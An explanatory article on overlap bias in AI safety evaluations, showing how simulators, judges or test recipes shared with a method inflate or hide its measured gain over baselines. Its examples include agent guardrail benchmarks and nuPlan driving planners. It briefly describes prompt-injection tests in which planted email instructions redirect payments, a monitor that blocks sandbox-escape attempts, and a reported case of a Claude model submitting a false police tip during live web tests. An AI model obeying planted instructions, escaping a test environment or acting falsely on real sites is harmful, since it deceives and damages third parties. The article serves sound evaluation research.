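# Baselines that share the proposed method's assumptions in AI safety evaluations

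## What is a baseline, and what makes a comparison clean?

A baseline is the reference point against which researchers measure something new. In a drug trial, it is a placebo or the standard treatment. In a study of an AI safety technique, it is an unprotected model, a simple rule or an older technique, and the reported gain is the difference between its score and the new technique's. If researchers built the technique with the same simulated environment, scoring rule or recipe for test cases that they later used to score it, part of the gain may come from that overlap and would disappear on a test built from different material. A baseline that shares the technique's assumptions creates a related problem, because both can fail in the same place without the comparison showing it.

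The problem is acute for AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to do things like read mail, edit files, run code and move money. Researchers test agents almost entirely in artificial environments. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) catalogued 40 benchmarks (published sets of tests) and found only one that ran on live systems. The people who build an artificial environment may well be the same people who built the technique being tested in it.

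### A filter and its test

A hypothetical small company uses an agent to read the office mail and pay invoices. The agent can act only by issuing tool calls, which are short structured commands such as "pay €400 to this account". Emails could carry hidden instructions to pay somebody else, so the company's engineers add a filter. The filter is a second language model that receives each proposed call along with the user's original request, and either lets the call run or blocks it. In a paper about the filter, the filter would be the proposed method.

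*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes filters of this sort, guardrails that intercept every tool call and either pass it, block it, or return corrective feedback for another attempt. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another, a classifier that detects a model's attempts to break out of a test environment, blocks the action before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

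An evaluation of the office filter has four parts. The system under test is the agent with the filter attached, together with the program that carries messages between the model and its tools. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a score for "an agent" always covers both model and program. The simulator stands in for the rest of the world, here a mock mailbox and a mock bank. The tasks are jobs for the agent, such as "pay the invoice in Tuesday's email", only some of which include a planted instruction in the email. The test logic decides whether a run counts as safe. It could be a ten-line program that searches the mock bank's ledger for a payment to the attacker, or an LLM judge, a language model that reads the record of the run and gives a verdict.

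If an agent runs on 100 tasks with a planted instruction and the attacker gets the money in 40 of them, the attack success rate is 40%. If the count drops to 10 with the filter switched on, the measured gain is 30 percentage points. *AgentDojo* (2024) is a benchmark with 629 security cases, each pairing an honest user's task with an attacker's goal. It likewise defines the attack success rate as the share of cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal, and it also reports how often the agent solves the user's task while under attack.

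A change to any of the four parts can change that number. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which runs agents on the same benchmark, has a strict measure that counts an attack as successful if the agent completes the attacker's goal with the right details, and a loose one that counts it if the agent even attempts the harmful action. In its trials, attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 had a success rate of zero under the default instructions. The records showed that the agent often put off payments whose details were incomplete, which probably accounted for some of its apparent safety. The experimenters therefore told it to act without asking for clarification.

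The choice of scoring method can even reverse a ranking. *OPENAGENTSAFETY* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 356 tasks on a sealed-off computer with a real command line, file system and browser, plus local copies of office websites. For each run, a script checked the computer's final state for damage such as a leaked document, and an LLM judge read the agent's reasoning and actions and also counted unsafe attempts that failed. The judge rated OpenAI's o3-mini the least safe of the seven, with unsafe behavior in 73% of the tasks where it met the hazard, and Claude Sonnet 4 the safest, at 49%. By the script, o3-mini was the safest at 32% and Claude Sonnet 4 the second worst, again at 49%. A plausible reason is that a less capable agent often starts something harmful and fails to finish it.

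Studies also differ in how many tries they give the attacker. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that allowed 392 tries per request for one attack method and a single try for another. An attack that works once in a hundred tries has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392, so the two success rates measured different things.

### Why researchers simulate

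Using real tools would remove the concern about the simulator, but the model's actions would then have real effects. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that in July 2026 Anthropic had a Claude model make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model submitted a false tip about a killing. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI make the general point in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the data leaks or other damage that the test is meant to predict.

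Simulation also lets researchers stage events that rarely happen. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends mock websites, documents and emails with planted hazards. It also recommends simulated versions of outside services, where an agent can delete records or transfer money without consequences.

Building a mock bank by hand takes time, and an agent may need dozens of such services. ToolEmu (Ruan et al., 2024) replaced the hand-built services with a language model. When the agent issues a tool call, such as a request for an account balance, GPT-4 writes a reply that the tool might plausibly return. The agent reads the reply and issues its next call, and this repeats until the agent finishes. Two language-model evaluators then score the whole exchange, one for safety and one for helpfulness. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru et al., 2025)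 used ToolEmu's adversarial version, in which each test case comes with notes on what the user's request leaves out and which actions would be risky. The emulator uses these notes to create situations in which the agent is likely to make a mistake.

ToolEmu covered 311 tools with 144 test cases. Li and colleagues estimate that a test takes about 15 minutes, compared with about 8 hours in a real sandbox. The faster tests were less accurate. Human reviewers confirmed that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified were real-world risks, and Li and colleagues treat the other 31.2% as false alarms.

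Emulation has improved since. Williams and colleagues gave their tool simulator, also a language model, the record of the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. Another model then had to pick the real run out of a pair. Without these aids the simulated run passed for the real one in 11.6% of pairs, and with all of them in 49.5%, which is close to a coin toss. (GPT-5.4 played both the simulator and the detective, so the second figure may be generous.)

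### Five things to compare the filter with

The 30-point gain came from comparing the office filter with nothing at all. There are other candidates. Invented results, on 100 tasks with a planted instruction and 100 ordinary ones, might look like this:

| What stands between agent and tools | Type of comparison | Attacks that succeed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No method | 40 | 80 |
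| A rule that blocks every call | Trivial rule | 0 | 0 |
| The filter, without the user's request | Ablation | 18 | 70 |
| Another group's filter | Rival technique | 14 | 77 |
| A person who approves each call | Human performance | 4 | 79 |
| The filter | Proposed method | 10 | 74 |

Comparing a filter with no filter can establish that it has an effect and how much it reduces the agent's ordinary work. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a guard that checks tool calls against formal rules, cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% for an unguarded agent to 5.9%. The share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the guard as deployed let the agent read records but not change them. On telecom tasks, which rarely require changing records, the success rate of direct attacks fell just as sharply, with no drop in the share of ordinary tasks completed.

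Researchers also need to compare a filter with a trivial rule, because a comparison with an unguarded agent cannot show whether something much simpler would have done as well. An agent that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so a study that reports only that rate cannot distinguish a good filter from a useless agent. Li and colleagues found that 24 of their 40 benchmarks measure safety alone. *CT0* (2026) tested two model-based guards on *AgentDojo* alongside a fixed text-matching rule. The rule stopped all 64 attacks, while the guards let 4 and 2 through. But the agent finished only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks under the rule, against 42 with no guard. With the better of the two guards, it finished one fewer of the 32 ordinary tasks than with no guard.

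Trivial baselines can be hard to beat. Williams and colleagues used a simulation to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release, and compared it with the naive forecast that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The simulation did better on 11 of 20 types of misbehaviour but was no better on average.

An ablation removes or replaces one part of the method. In the table, hiding the user's request from the filter lets eight more attacks through, so the request accounts for eight of the thirty points. Bonagiri and colleagues ran this type of comparison on a safety prompt. Telling agents that they could quit a task raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3, and adding instructions about when they must quit brought the increase to 0.40. More than half of the improvement therefore came from the instructions about when to quit. Ablations show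 how much each part of a design contributes, but they are much weaker evidence on whether the design is good, since the stripped-down version keeps most of its assumptions.

Anyone choosing between filters will care most about the comparison with the rival technique. *ToolSafe* (2026) tested its own guard model in two frameworks. LlamaFirewall, an existing framework, aborts the task when it detects an attack, while a new framework passes the guard's feedback to the agent. Aborting made the agent safer but noticeably reduced the ordinary work it completed, whereas feedback improved both safety and task completion. Because both frameworks used the same guard, the comparison separates the effect of what happens after an alarm from how well the guard detects attacks. In the invented table, the filter stops four more attacks than its rival and loses three more ordinary tasks, but with 100 tasks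 of each sort, differences that small could easily be due to chance.

Human performance shows roughly how much a method could still improve. If a careful reviewer with the same information lets four attacks through and the filter lets ten through, at least six of the filter's misses were avoidable. People can also check the tasks. Anthropic recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same pass-or-fail verdict, and which the experts could pass themselves. We learn very little about a filter from its failure on a task that no expert could pass.

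### What makes a comparison clean

A comparison is clean when a reader can attribute the measured difference to the method. All the methods being compared should be evaluated on the same test, and that test should not be part of one of the methods. People often check the first condition and assume that they have also checked the second.

In a common test, all methods face the same tasks, simulator, test logic and number of tries, and use the same agent. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), on language models that control robots, treats each guardrail as a module that plugs into one fixed agent. Since only the module changes, any change in the score ought to come from the guardrail. The benchmark also uses harmless instructions to measure how often each guardrail intervenes wrongly and how many tasks the agent still completes.

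Testing two systems under identical conditions does not guarantee that they are treated equally. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case where attacks truly succeed half the time against each system, and the same judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly. The expected measured attack success rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different mistakes on each.

Now suppose that the office filter and its rival face the same test, but the engineers trained the filter on thousands of runs in the mock bank where the test takes place. The rival's builders never had access to that bank. The comparison is not clean, because the filter may have learned quirks of the mock bank, such as the wording of its error messages, that won't help at a real one.

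*GuardianAgentBench* comes close to this situation. Its developers sorted agents' failures on their benchmark into a taxonomy, then built three guardrails, each aimed at a frequent failure. They present the guardrails as a proof of concept, and fitting a remedy to known faults is ordinary engineering. But a gain on the same benchmark would mainly show that the guardrails work on faults their designers had already seen there. By contrast, Bonagiri and colleagues had a researcher who knew nothing about ToolEmu or their experiment write their instructions about when to quit, which kept knowledge of the 144 test cases out of the method.

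An overlap is an ingredient shared by a method and its test, by a baseline and its test, or by the method and the baseline. Overlap bias is the part of a measured gain that comes from the overlap and would vanish under an independent test. An independent baseline avoids this bias by relying on none of the proposed method's assumptions and facing a test built from neither competitor. For the office filter, a shared simulator means the engineers tuned the filter in the same mock bank that later tests it. Shared test logic means the rule or LLM judge that marks the runs also helped to shape the filter, for instance by labelling its training examples. Shared task construction means one recipe produced both the filter's training cases and the test cases, so the test consists of attacks the filter's designers already had in mind.

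## How does a shared assumption change the measured gain?

A test score is the sum of three quantities. For a method m in a test e:

score of m in e = t(m) + b_e(m) + noise

The true value t(m) is how well the method would perform in actual use. For the office filter, that might be the share of real attacks it would stop. The test-specific error b_e(m) is the amount by which the test's average result would differ from t(m) even after unlimited repetitions. Noise is the effect of chance on a particular run, such as which cases the researchers drew and what the agent did in each.

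Subtracting the baseline's score from the method's gives:

measured gain = true gain + b_e(method) − b_e(baseline) + noise

The error in the measured gain is the difference between the errors in the two methods' scores. If a mock bank makes attacks easier to stop and adds ten points to every filter's score, the measured gain doesn't change. Overlap is one reason a test may overstate one method more than the other, and the part of the difference it causes is the overlap bias. Scores for independent methods also contain errors, but these are usually smaller and have no consistent direction.

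A single test cannot separate a method's true score, t(m), from the error, b_e(m), since a score of 93% could be a true 93% or a true 70% plus an error of 23 points. Researchers can estimate the error by crossed evaluation, testing each method on every simulator or judge, including those it was not built with. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models handle people's emotions, ran its tests with two language models as the simulator, and each simulator gave a higher score to its own model. Once the experimenters removed the self-scored models, the two rankings nearly agreed, with a correlation of 0.93.

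### Why choosing by score makes the error positive

If nobody has fitted a method to the test, b_e(m) is as likely to be negative as positive. Choosing the method by its score makes b_e(m) more likely to be positive. Suppose two candidate filters each truly stop 50 attacks in 100, and the test's error for each is +10 or −10 with equal chance, independently. In three cases out of four, at least one filter scores 60, and the engineers pick that one. In the fourth case, both score 40. The chosen filter's score therefore averages 55, although both filters truly stop 50 attacks and the test's error for each averages zero.

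In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) proved the general result for business decisions. If people rank options by imperfect estimates and choose the top one, they should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even when the estimates are unbiased. When the options are equally good and the errors are independent, the winner's estimate is too high on average by 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error with three options, and by about 2 with 30.

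The excess falls slowly as the options differ more, because the best one then tends to be chosen for its true value. The original paper put the excess at 0.22 when the three true values lie one standard deviation apart, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this to 0.54 in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* after finding an error in their simulation. When the values lie three standard deviations apart, the excess is 0.07. A team choosing among ten variants of one filter, all about equally good, is close to the worst case.

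Training is selection on a much larger scale. Each round keeps the changes that raise the score in the simulator, whether they improve the method or fit a quirk of the simulator. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in robots that learn to balance a ball or a pole. They trained the robot's controller on a sample of simulated worlds that differed in properties such as mass and friction, and proved that its score on that sample overstates, on average, what even the best possible controller would achieve across all such worlds. This happens because training can pick whichever controller does best on the sample, and that controller must score at least as well there as the one that is best overall. Muratore and colleagues call the excess the simulation optimization bias.

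Researchers seldom give the baseline the same treatment. They usually run an existing technique unchanged, so b_e(baseline) does not tend to be positive, while b_e(method) does. The measured gain then includes all of the method's excess.

### A hundred hazards

Suppose an agent can meet 100 hazards at work, all equally common and equally harmful. A simulator represents 70 of them, and its builders never thought of the other 30. A team develops and tests a method in this simulator and could compare it with any of three baselines, A, B and C. Only B comes from the same simulator.

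| | Caught of the 70 simulated | Caught of the other 30 | Measured score | True score | Test-specific error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed method | 65 | 5 | 92.9% | 70% | +22.9 |
| Baseline A (independent) | 40 | 18 | 57.1% | 58% | −0.9 |
| Baseline B (same simulator) | 60 | 4 | 85.7% | 64% | +21.7 |
| Baseline C (independent) | 50 | 25 | 71.4% | 75% | −3.6 |

Against baseline A, the measured gain is 35.7 points and the true gain is 12, so the method is better by about a third of the measured amount. Almost all of the excess arises because the test overstates the method's score by 22.9 points. The remaining 0.9 arises because it slightly understates A's. This is the usual result when the test shares an assumption with the method but not with the baseline.

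The method's measured gain over baseline C is 21.4 points, but C catches 75 hazards and the method catches 70. A team that trusted the test would replace C with the method and miss five more hazards. A benchmark for driving software has produced the same kind of reversal with real systems.

The size of the error depends on how often the missing hazards occur. If each of the 30 missing hazards came up half as often as each of the 70 simulated ones, the method's true advantage over C would be about 6 points. If each came up three-quarters as often, the two would perform equally well. When a simulator omits hazards, determining which system is better therefore requires an estimate, from outside the simulator, of how often those hazards occur.

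Physicists who work out the shape of a hidden object from the waves it reflects have long called this sort of overlap an "inverse crime": using the same mathematical model to produce artificial test data and to interpret them. David Colton and Rainer Kress write in a standard textbook that the program that produces the data must have no connection with the one that interprets them. Wirgin (2018) partly defends the practice in *The inverse crime*. One of his examples tries to locate a flat mirror from a single reflected wave, using the exact formula that generated the data. The technique fails even though its assumptions are perfectly true, because infinitely many positions fit the data. Finding the right position requires a second wave of another frequency.

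The same reasoning applies to agents. When a test shares a method's assumptions, its results are weak evidence that the method works but fairly good evidence of where it fails. The five simulated hazards that the method misses in the table are faults worth fixing, regardless of who built the simulator.

### When the method and the baseline share a blind spot

Baseline B gives the most accurate comparison of the three. The measured gain is 7.1 points, close to the true gain of 6, because the test overstates both competitors by nearly the same amount and the errors mostly cancel. Medical statisticians have found the same pattern when comparing two diagnostic tests against an imperfect reference test. In the simulations of *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the estimated difference in accuracy was strongly biased only if one test's mistakes closely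 tracked the reference's and the other's did not.

But the cancellation keeps only the difference between the two methods accurate. The method misses 25 of the 30 omitted hazards and B misses 26, so at least 21 get past both, and nothing in the comparison would reveal this. On the test, the method misses 7% of hazards, but its real miss rate is 30%. The comparison is therefore a good guide to which of the two to install, but a very bad guide to whether either is safe enough to install.

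The cancellation also fails when researchers report a ratio. On the 70 simulated hazards, B misses 10 and the method misses 5, so researchers could accurately report that the method halved misses. Over all 100 hazards, however, it cut misses by a sixth, from 36 to 30. In the diagnostic study, the bias was likewise larger for odds ratios, and with them it appeared even when errors were uncorrelated.

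Models can share blind spots without sharing a simulator. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did highly accurate models from different companies. Two guard models from rival firms may therefore share many errors, so choosing a baseline from another company does not guarantee that it is independent.

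LLM judges that share assumptions can miss the same failures. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their mistakes had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one. No way of counting the nine votes could have produced the right answer on those 51 items.

### When overlap hides a gain

The bias reverses when the overlap is with the baseline. If we swap the roles in the table, the simulator-built filter, which catches 65 and 5, is the established technique, and C, built from records of real incidents, is the new one. C's measured gain is −21.4 points, so the researchers would probably drop it, even though its true gain is +5. This case may well be common where a benchmark has been in use for years, because the established techniques have been adjusted to it over that time.

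Overlap can also leave less room for improvement. Yu, Fennel and colleagues found this in computer forecasts of the Gulf of Mexico (*Evaluation of nonidentical versus identical twin approaches for observation impact assessments*, 2019). To test how much new measurements improve a forecast, they had one simulation stand in for the real ocean, fed artificial measurements from it to a forecasting model, and checked how much closer the forecast came to the simulation. They did this twice, once with a different ocean model standing in for the real ocean and once with the forecasting model itself, run with different starting conditions and winds.

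| Reduction in forecast error | A different model plays the ocean | The same model plays the ocean |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, satellite data only | 29% | 45% |
| Current speed and direction, satellite data only | 25% | 46% |
| Salinity, satellite data only | 11% | 21% |
| Salinity, satellite data plus wide underwater sampling | 23% | 27% |

When the same model simulated the ocean and forecast it, the satellite data looked far more useful than they did with different models. The underwater measurements looked less useful, adding 6 points to the salinity result instead of 12. Yu and colleagues attribute both results to the shared physics. Once the satellite data had corrected the surface, a forecasting model with exactly the right equations could work out much of what lay below, which left less for the underwater measurements to correct. A budget based on the same-model results would have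 spent too little on underwater instruments.

A simulator can pass a common check for realism and still bias the comparison, as the shared-model version did. In that version, the forecast drifted from the simulated ocean by 0.040 cm of sea level a day, almost the same as the 0.042 cm a day by which an uncorrected forecast drifts from the real ocean.

Judges can understate a gain without any overlap at all, simply by making mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the formula. If a judge recognises good outputs with probability q1 and bad ones with probability q0, then on average:

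measured share of good outputs = (q0 + q1 − 1) × true share + (1 − q0)

If a judge passes 90% of safe runs and 30% of unsafe ones, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by 0.6, the difference between those two rates. An agent that is truly safe in 60% of runs scores 66%, and one that is truly safe in 90% scores 84%, so a true gain of 30 points becomes a measured gain of 18.

This holds as long as the judge makes mistakes at the same rates for both systems, and overlap breaks that condition. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* reports that a classifier's measured accuracy is commonly too low when its mistakes are independent of those in the reference data, and tends to be too high when the two are strongly correlated. Kim and colleagues observed errors in both directions when they used one model's answers as the answer key for others. The key inflated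 the scores of weaker models because it counted wrong answers as right when the key model had given the same ones, and the inflation was often largest for models from the same company. It lowered the scores of stronger models because it counted their right answers as wrong on questions the key model had got wrong. The measured gain would therefore be too small for a method that takes a model from below the judge's level to above it.

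### Why more test cases do not help

The usual response to a doubtful result is to run a bigger test, which reduces noise but doesn't correct the error from a shared assumption. If the researchers test the method and baseline C on 70 cases each, drawn at random from the simulator, the measured gain of 21.4 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9 to 34. With 7,000 cases each, the interval narrows to between 20 and 23, but the true gain is still −5. The larger test makes the researchers more confident in a wrong answer because all 7,000 cases are variations on the same 70 hazards.

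A bigger test reduces the part of the optimizer's curse that comes from chance in which tasks are sampled. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured this part on public rankings of language models in *SOTA or Luck?*. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two of 173 models tied for first place with 79.2%, and Xu and colleagues estimate that about 0.9 points of this was luck. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimate for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. It shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks would halve it.

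Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, describe a similar pattern in programs that diagnose brain disorders. Published accuracy falls as studies get larger, even though more training data should raise it. They attribute this to small studies overfitting their test data more and to researchers publishing mostly high scores. Both effects fade as the sample grows. If a gain disappears in larger studies, it was partly due to luck or overfitting, but even a gain that holds steady could be entirely due to overlap.

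A held-out test consists of cases that nobody used in designing or training the method, so the method can't score higher by being tested on cases it trained on. If the held-out cases come from the same simulator, though, the test has the same limit, because they still contain the simulator's quirks and lack the 30 hazards.

The number of independent simulators or judges has to grow. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) used 350,000 verdicts from LLM judges to split the variation in scores into parts. One part is a particular judge's tendency to favour a particular system, which is b_e(m) with the judge as the test. Adding judges shrinks this part but adding questions does not, so a fixed number of judges puts a ceiling on reliability, the share of the variation in systems' scores that reflects real differences between them. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions, the reliability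 of a single up-to-date judge giving marks from 0 to 5 could not exceed about 0.80, however many questions it marked.

The ceiling depends on the experiment's design. It was 0.60 when Anand added three other judges to the pool, including a deliberately weak one, and 0.986 in a smaller experiment where the judges only had to say which of two answers was better. In that format, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, but researchers can remove most of this bias by running every comparison in both orders.

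Extra judges help only to the extent that their errors differ. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that a panel of ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system was significantly better only when the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors.

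## What happens when the method and the test use the same simulator?

The hundred hazards in the last section were invented, so the size of the bias was invented too. Measuring such a bias in practice requires replacing the simulator, keeping everything else the same and checking whether the method's lead changes. Researchers have done this with driving software and with chatbots trained on simulated users. The closest equivalent in agent safety is a training method that its developers tested on three sets of cases, some of which differed more from their own simulator than others.

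### Driving in traffic that follows the planner's own formula

nuPlan is a public benchmark for planners, the part of a self-driving system that decides where the car goes next. It draws on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Each test starts from a recorded scene and runs for 15 seconds, with the planner in control of one car. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines progress, comfort, respect for the speed limit and distance from a collision. A serious failure, such as causing a crash, usually reduces the score for that scene to zero.

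Something also has to move the other cars. In one version of the test, they repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. In the other, they follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula from 2000 for how a driver follows the car in front:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v0)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v0 its target speed, s the gap to the car in front and s\* the gap the driver wants to keep. The constant a limits the acceleration, and δ controls how the acceleration falls as the car nears its target speed. A car following this formula speeds up on an open road and brakes as the gap closes. The formula doesn't represent a car merging from the side or waiting at a junction.

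*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) introduced PDM-Closed, a planner that uses the same formula to control its own movements. The planner first finds the centre line of the lanes along its route and predicts where other road users will go. It then runs the formula at five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, along the centre line and along parallel lines a metre to either side. This gives 15 candidate paths, each four seconds long. For each candidate, the planner simulates how the car would move if it tried to follow that path, using a faster copy of nuPlan's steering controller and vehicle model with the same settings. It scores the results with a function that closely resembles the benchmark's and chooses the path with the highest score. If that path leads to a crash within two seconds, the planner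 brakes hard instead.

PDM-Closed therefore shares with its test the driving formula, the model of how the car responds to steering, and most of the scoring rule. But it predicts that other cars will hold their current speed and direction, not that they will follow the formula. This may still suit the simulator, because cars that stick to the middle of their lane and respond only to the car in front will seldom depart much from that prediction.

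On 1,118 scenes, PDM-Closed scored 92 in traffic driven by the formula and 93 in recorded traffic. The best outside planner that had learned from recorded human driving scored 72 and 73. The lead was 20 points both times, so the shared formula seems to have contributed little to it on these scenes. Both versions of the test included the other two shared ingredients, so we can't tell from this comparison what they contributed. The formula alone, without the candidate paths and the scoring, scored 77 and 76. Some of the 15 to 17 points that PDM-Closed added may come from choosing paths with a near-copy of the marking scheme.

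Dauner and colleagues warned that the formula made the surrounding traffic unrealistically passive, and called for something better. In November 2025, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced it with a neural network that generates humanlike traffic. The network controls the cars most likely to interact with the tested one, and the rest repeat their recordings. Peng and colleagues ran the same planners in both kinds of traffic, on a random set of scenes and on a hard set of rare, difficult ones:

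| Planner | Random set, formula traffic | Random set, learned traffic | Hard set, formula traffic | Hard set, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 91.64 | 90.62 | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| The bare formula | 72.42 | 70.75 | 62.26 | 57.49 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 78.86 | 84.98 | 60.34 | 73.41 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 83.21 | 88.46 | 68.83 | 75.70 |
| RasterModel (learned) | 68.64 | 66.28 | 52.44 | 51.12 |
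| The human driver's recorded path | 75.86 | 94.25 | 68.80 | 85.85 |

On the hard set, PDM-Closed went from leading PlanTF by 14.9 points to trailing it by 6.1, and from leading Diffusion-Planner by 6.4 to trailing it by 8.4. On the random set, its lead over PlanTF shrank from 12.8 points to 5.6, but it was still the best planner in both kinds of traffic. Someone choosing a planner for ordinary scenes would therefore choose it on either benchmark.

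### Does the new traffic favour the other side?

Peng and colleagues conclude that the simple traffic had inflated the scores of rule-based planners and that their own benchmark is fairer. The first conclusion is well supported. All three of the tested planners that contain the formula lost points on both sets. Four of the five purely learned planners gained points. The controller, the vehicle model and the main score stayed the same, so the change in traffic is the obvious explanation. Even the bare formula, which contains no copy of the scoring rule, lost 4.8 points on the hard set.

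The second half is harder to establish because the new traffic model and the planners that gained were both trained on recorded human driving. Diffusion-Planner even uses the same type of neural network as the traffic model. Peng and colleagues may have replaced an overlap that helped one group of planners with one that helps the other.

The recorded human path gained about 17 points on the hard set, more than any planner. The higher score may be a correction, since a person drove that path, presumably without incident, and a simulation that gives it only 69 points is probably getting something wrong about the traffic. But the path may also have gained because many of the surrounding cars now repeat the recording it came from, so it fits their movements even though it doesn't react to them. A planner that has learned to imitate recorded drivers could get some of the same benefit.

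Resemblance to the traffic does not fully explain which planners gained. It should have helped RasterModel, which lost a little on both sets. It should have helped Diffusion-Planner most, but on the hard set that planner gained about half as much as PlanTF, although it started from a higher score. The 2023 results also suggest that recorded traffic does little by itself to help imitators, since it raised the three outside learned planners by only 1 to 4 points. However, those were mostly ordinary scenes, and the reversal occurred on hard ones.

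Peng and colleagues also checked both kinds of traffic against the recordings. The rate of collisions involving the tested car was 1.45% in the new traffic and 2.33% in the formula's traffic, compared with 1.53% when the other cars followed their recordings. The new traffic also came much closer to the recorded pattern of near misses than the formula's did. But Diffusion-Planner drove the tested car in all these checks, so they are good evidence that the new traffic is realistic around a learned planner but don't show how realistic it is around PDM-Closed.

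The reversal also depends on how the planners are scored. In the new traffic, PDM-Closed avoided crashes and other major failures in 80.9% of the hard scenes and PlanTF in 79.4%, so a buyer who cared only about those failures would have little reason to prefer PlanTF. PlanTF's higher score comes from driving more smoothly and efficiently in the scenes where neither planner had a major failure.

PDM-Closed's lead on hard scenes clearly depended on the traffic, but it's much less clear which planner would do better on a real road. To find out, researchers would need road trials or a third kind of traffic that isn't based on the formula or the recordings.

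### Assistants trained with simulated users

Chatbots are easier to test in their real environment, because researchers can recruit people to talk to them. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained several copies of one small assistant, each with a different simulated user, and then tested them with real people. In training, a language model played the user for up to five exchanges. Two LLM judges then scored the conversation, and the training algorithm reinforced behavior that scored well. The judges and the algorithm were the same for every copy.

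The simplest simulated user was a language model told to act like a person pursuing a given goal. A second version opened with a real person's first message, and a third played a persona, such as an impatient user. For the fourth, Suh and colleagues trained the same model further on what real people typed in WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations. The difference matters because role-playing models tend to be cooperative and well organised, while real people leave things out and rephrase their requests confusingly.

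Suh and colleagues then carried out a crossed evaluation, a check that dialogue researchers used long before language models. They added a fifth user for testing only, trained on WildChat conversations from a different period and with different chatbots. The scores are out of 100:

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with simple role-play | Trained with real openings | Trained with personas | Trained with the WildChat user |
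|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| WildChat user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second WildChat user | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Some of these simulated users are harder to satisfy than others, so only scores within a row are comparable. When tested with the simple role-playing user, the assistant trained with that user gained 20.0 points over the untrained one, and the assistant trained with the WildChat user gained 20.2. Anyone who tested only with this user would have concluded that the choice of training user made no difference. According to Suh and colleagues, earlier studies had tested assistants this way, with the simulator used in training. With the second WildChat user, which neither assistant had trained with, the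 assistant trained with the role-playing user gained 11.9 points and the one trained with the first WildChat user gained 21.7.

The recruited users also preferred the assistant trained with the WildChat user to the one trained with simple role-play. In the study, 283 people worked on a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. They saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side for at least five turns and picked the better one each time. The role-play-trained assistant had gained 20 points in simulation, but people showed no detectable preference for it over the untrained assistant. It won 50.6% of those comparisons (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%). The assistant trained with the WildChat user won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant (54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% with the role-play-trained one.

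The crossed evaluation revealed the problem but understated it. Even with the WildChat users, the role-play-trained assistant scored about 12 points higher than the untrained one, while people could hardly tell them apart. One possible reason is that the scores in the table seem to come from the same two judges that gave the training rewards, so anything an assistant had learned to do to raise those judges' scores would help it in every row. People also did only writing tasks, while the simulated users made many kinds of requests.

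Suh and colleagues also compared the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real conversations, using three other judges. The role-play-trained assistant won 55.4% of comparisons with the untrained one, much closer to what people reported. The assistant trained with the WildChat user won 68.4%, but WildBench also comes from WildChat. The test and the simulator therefore represent the same population of users, even though the test conversations weren't in the training data. The same assistant's win rate was ten points lower among recruited people, who had no such connection to the simulator, though the change of tasks could account for some of that difference.

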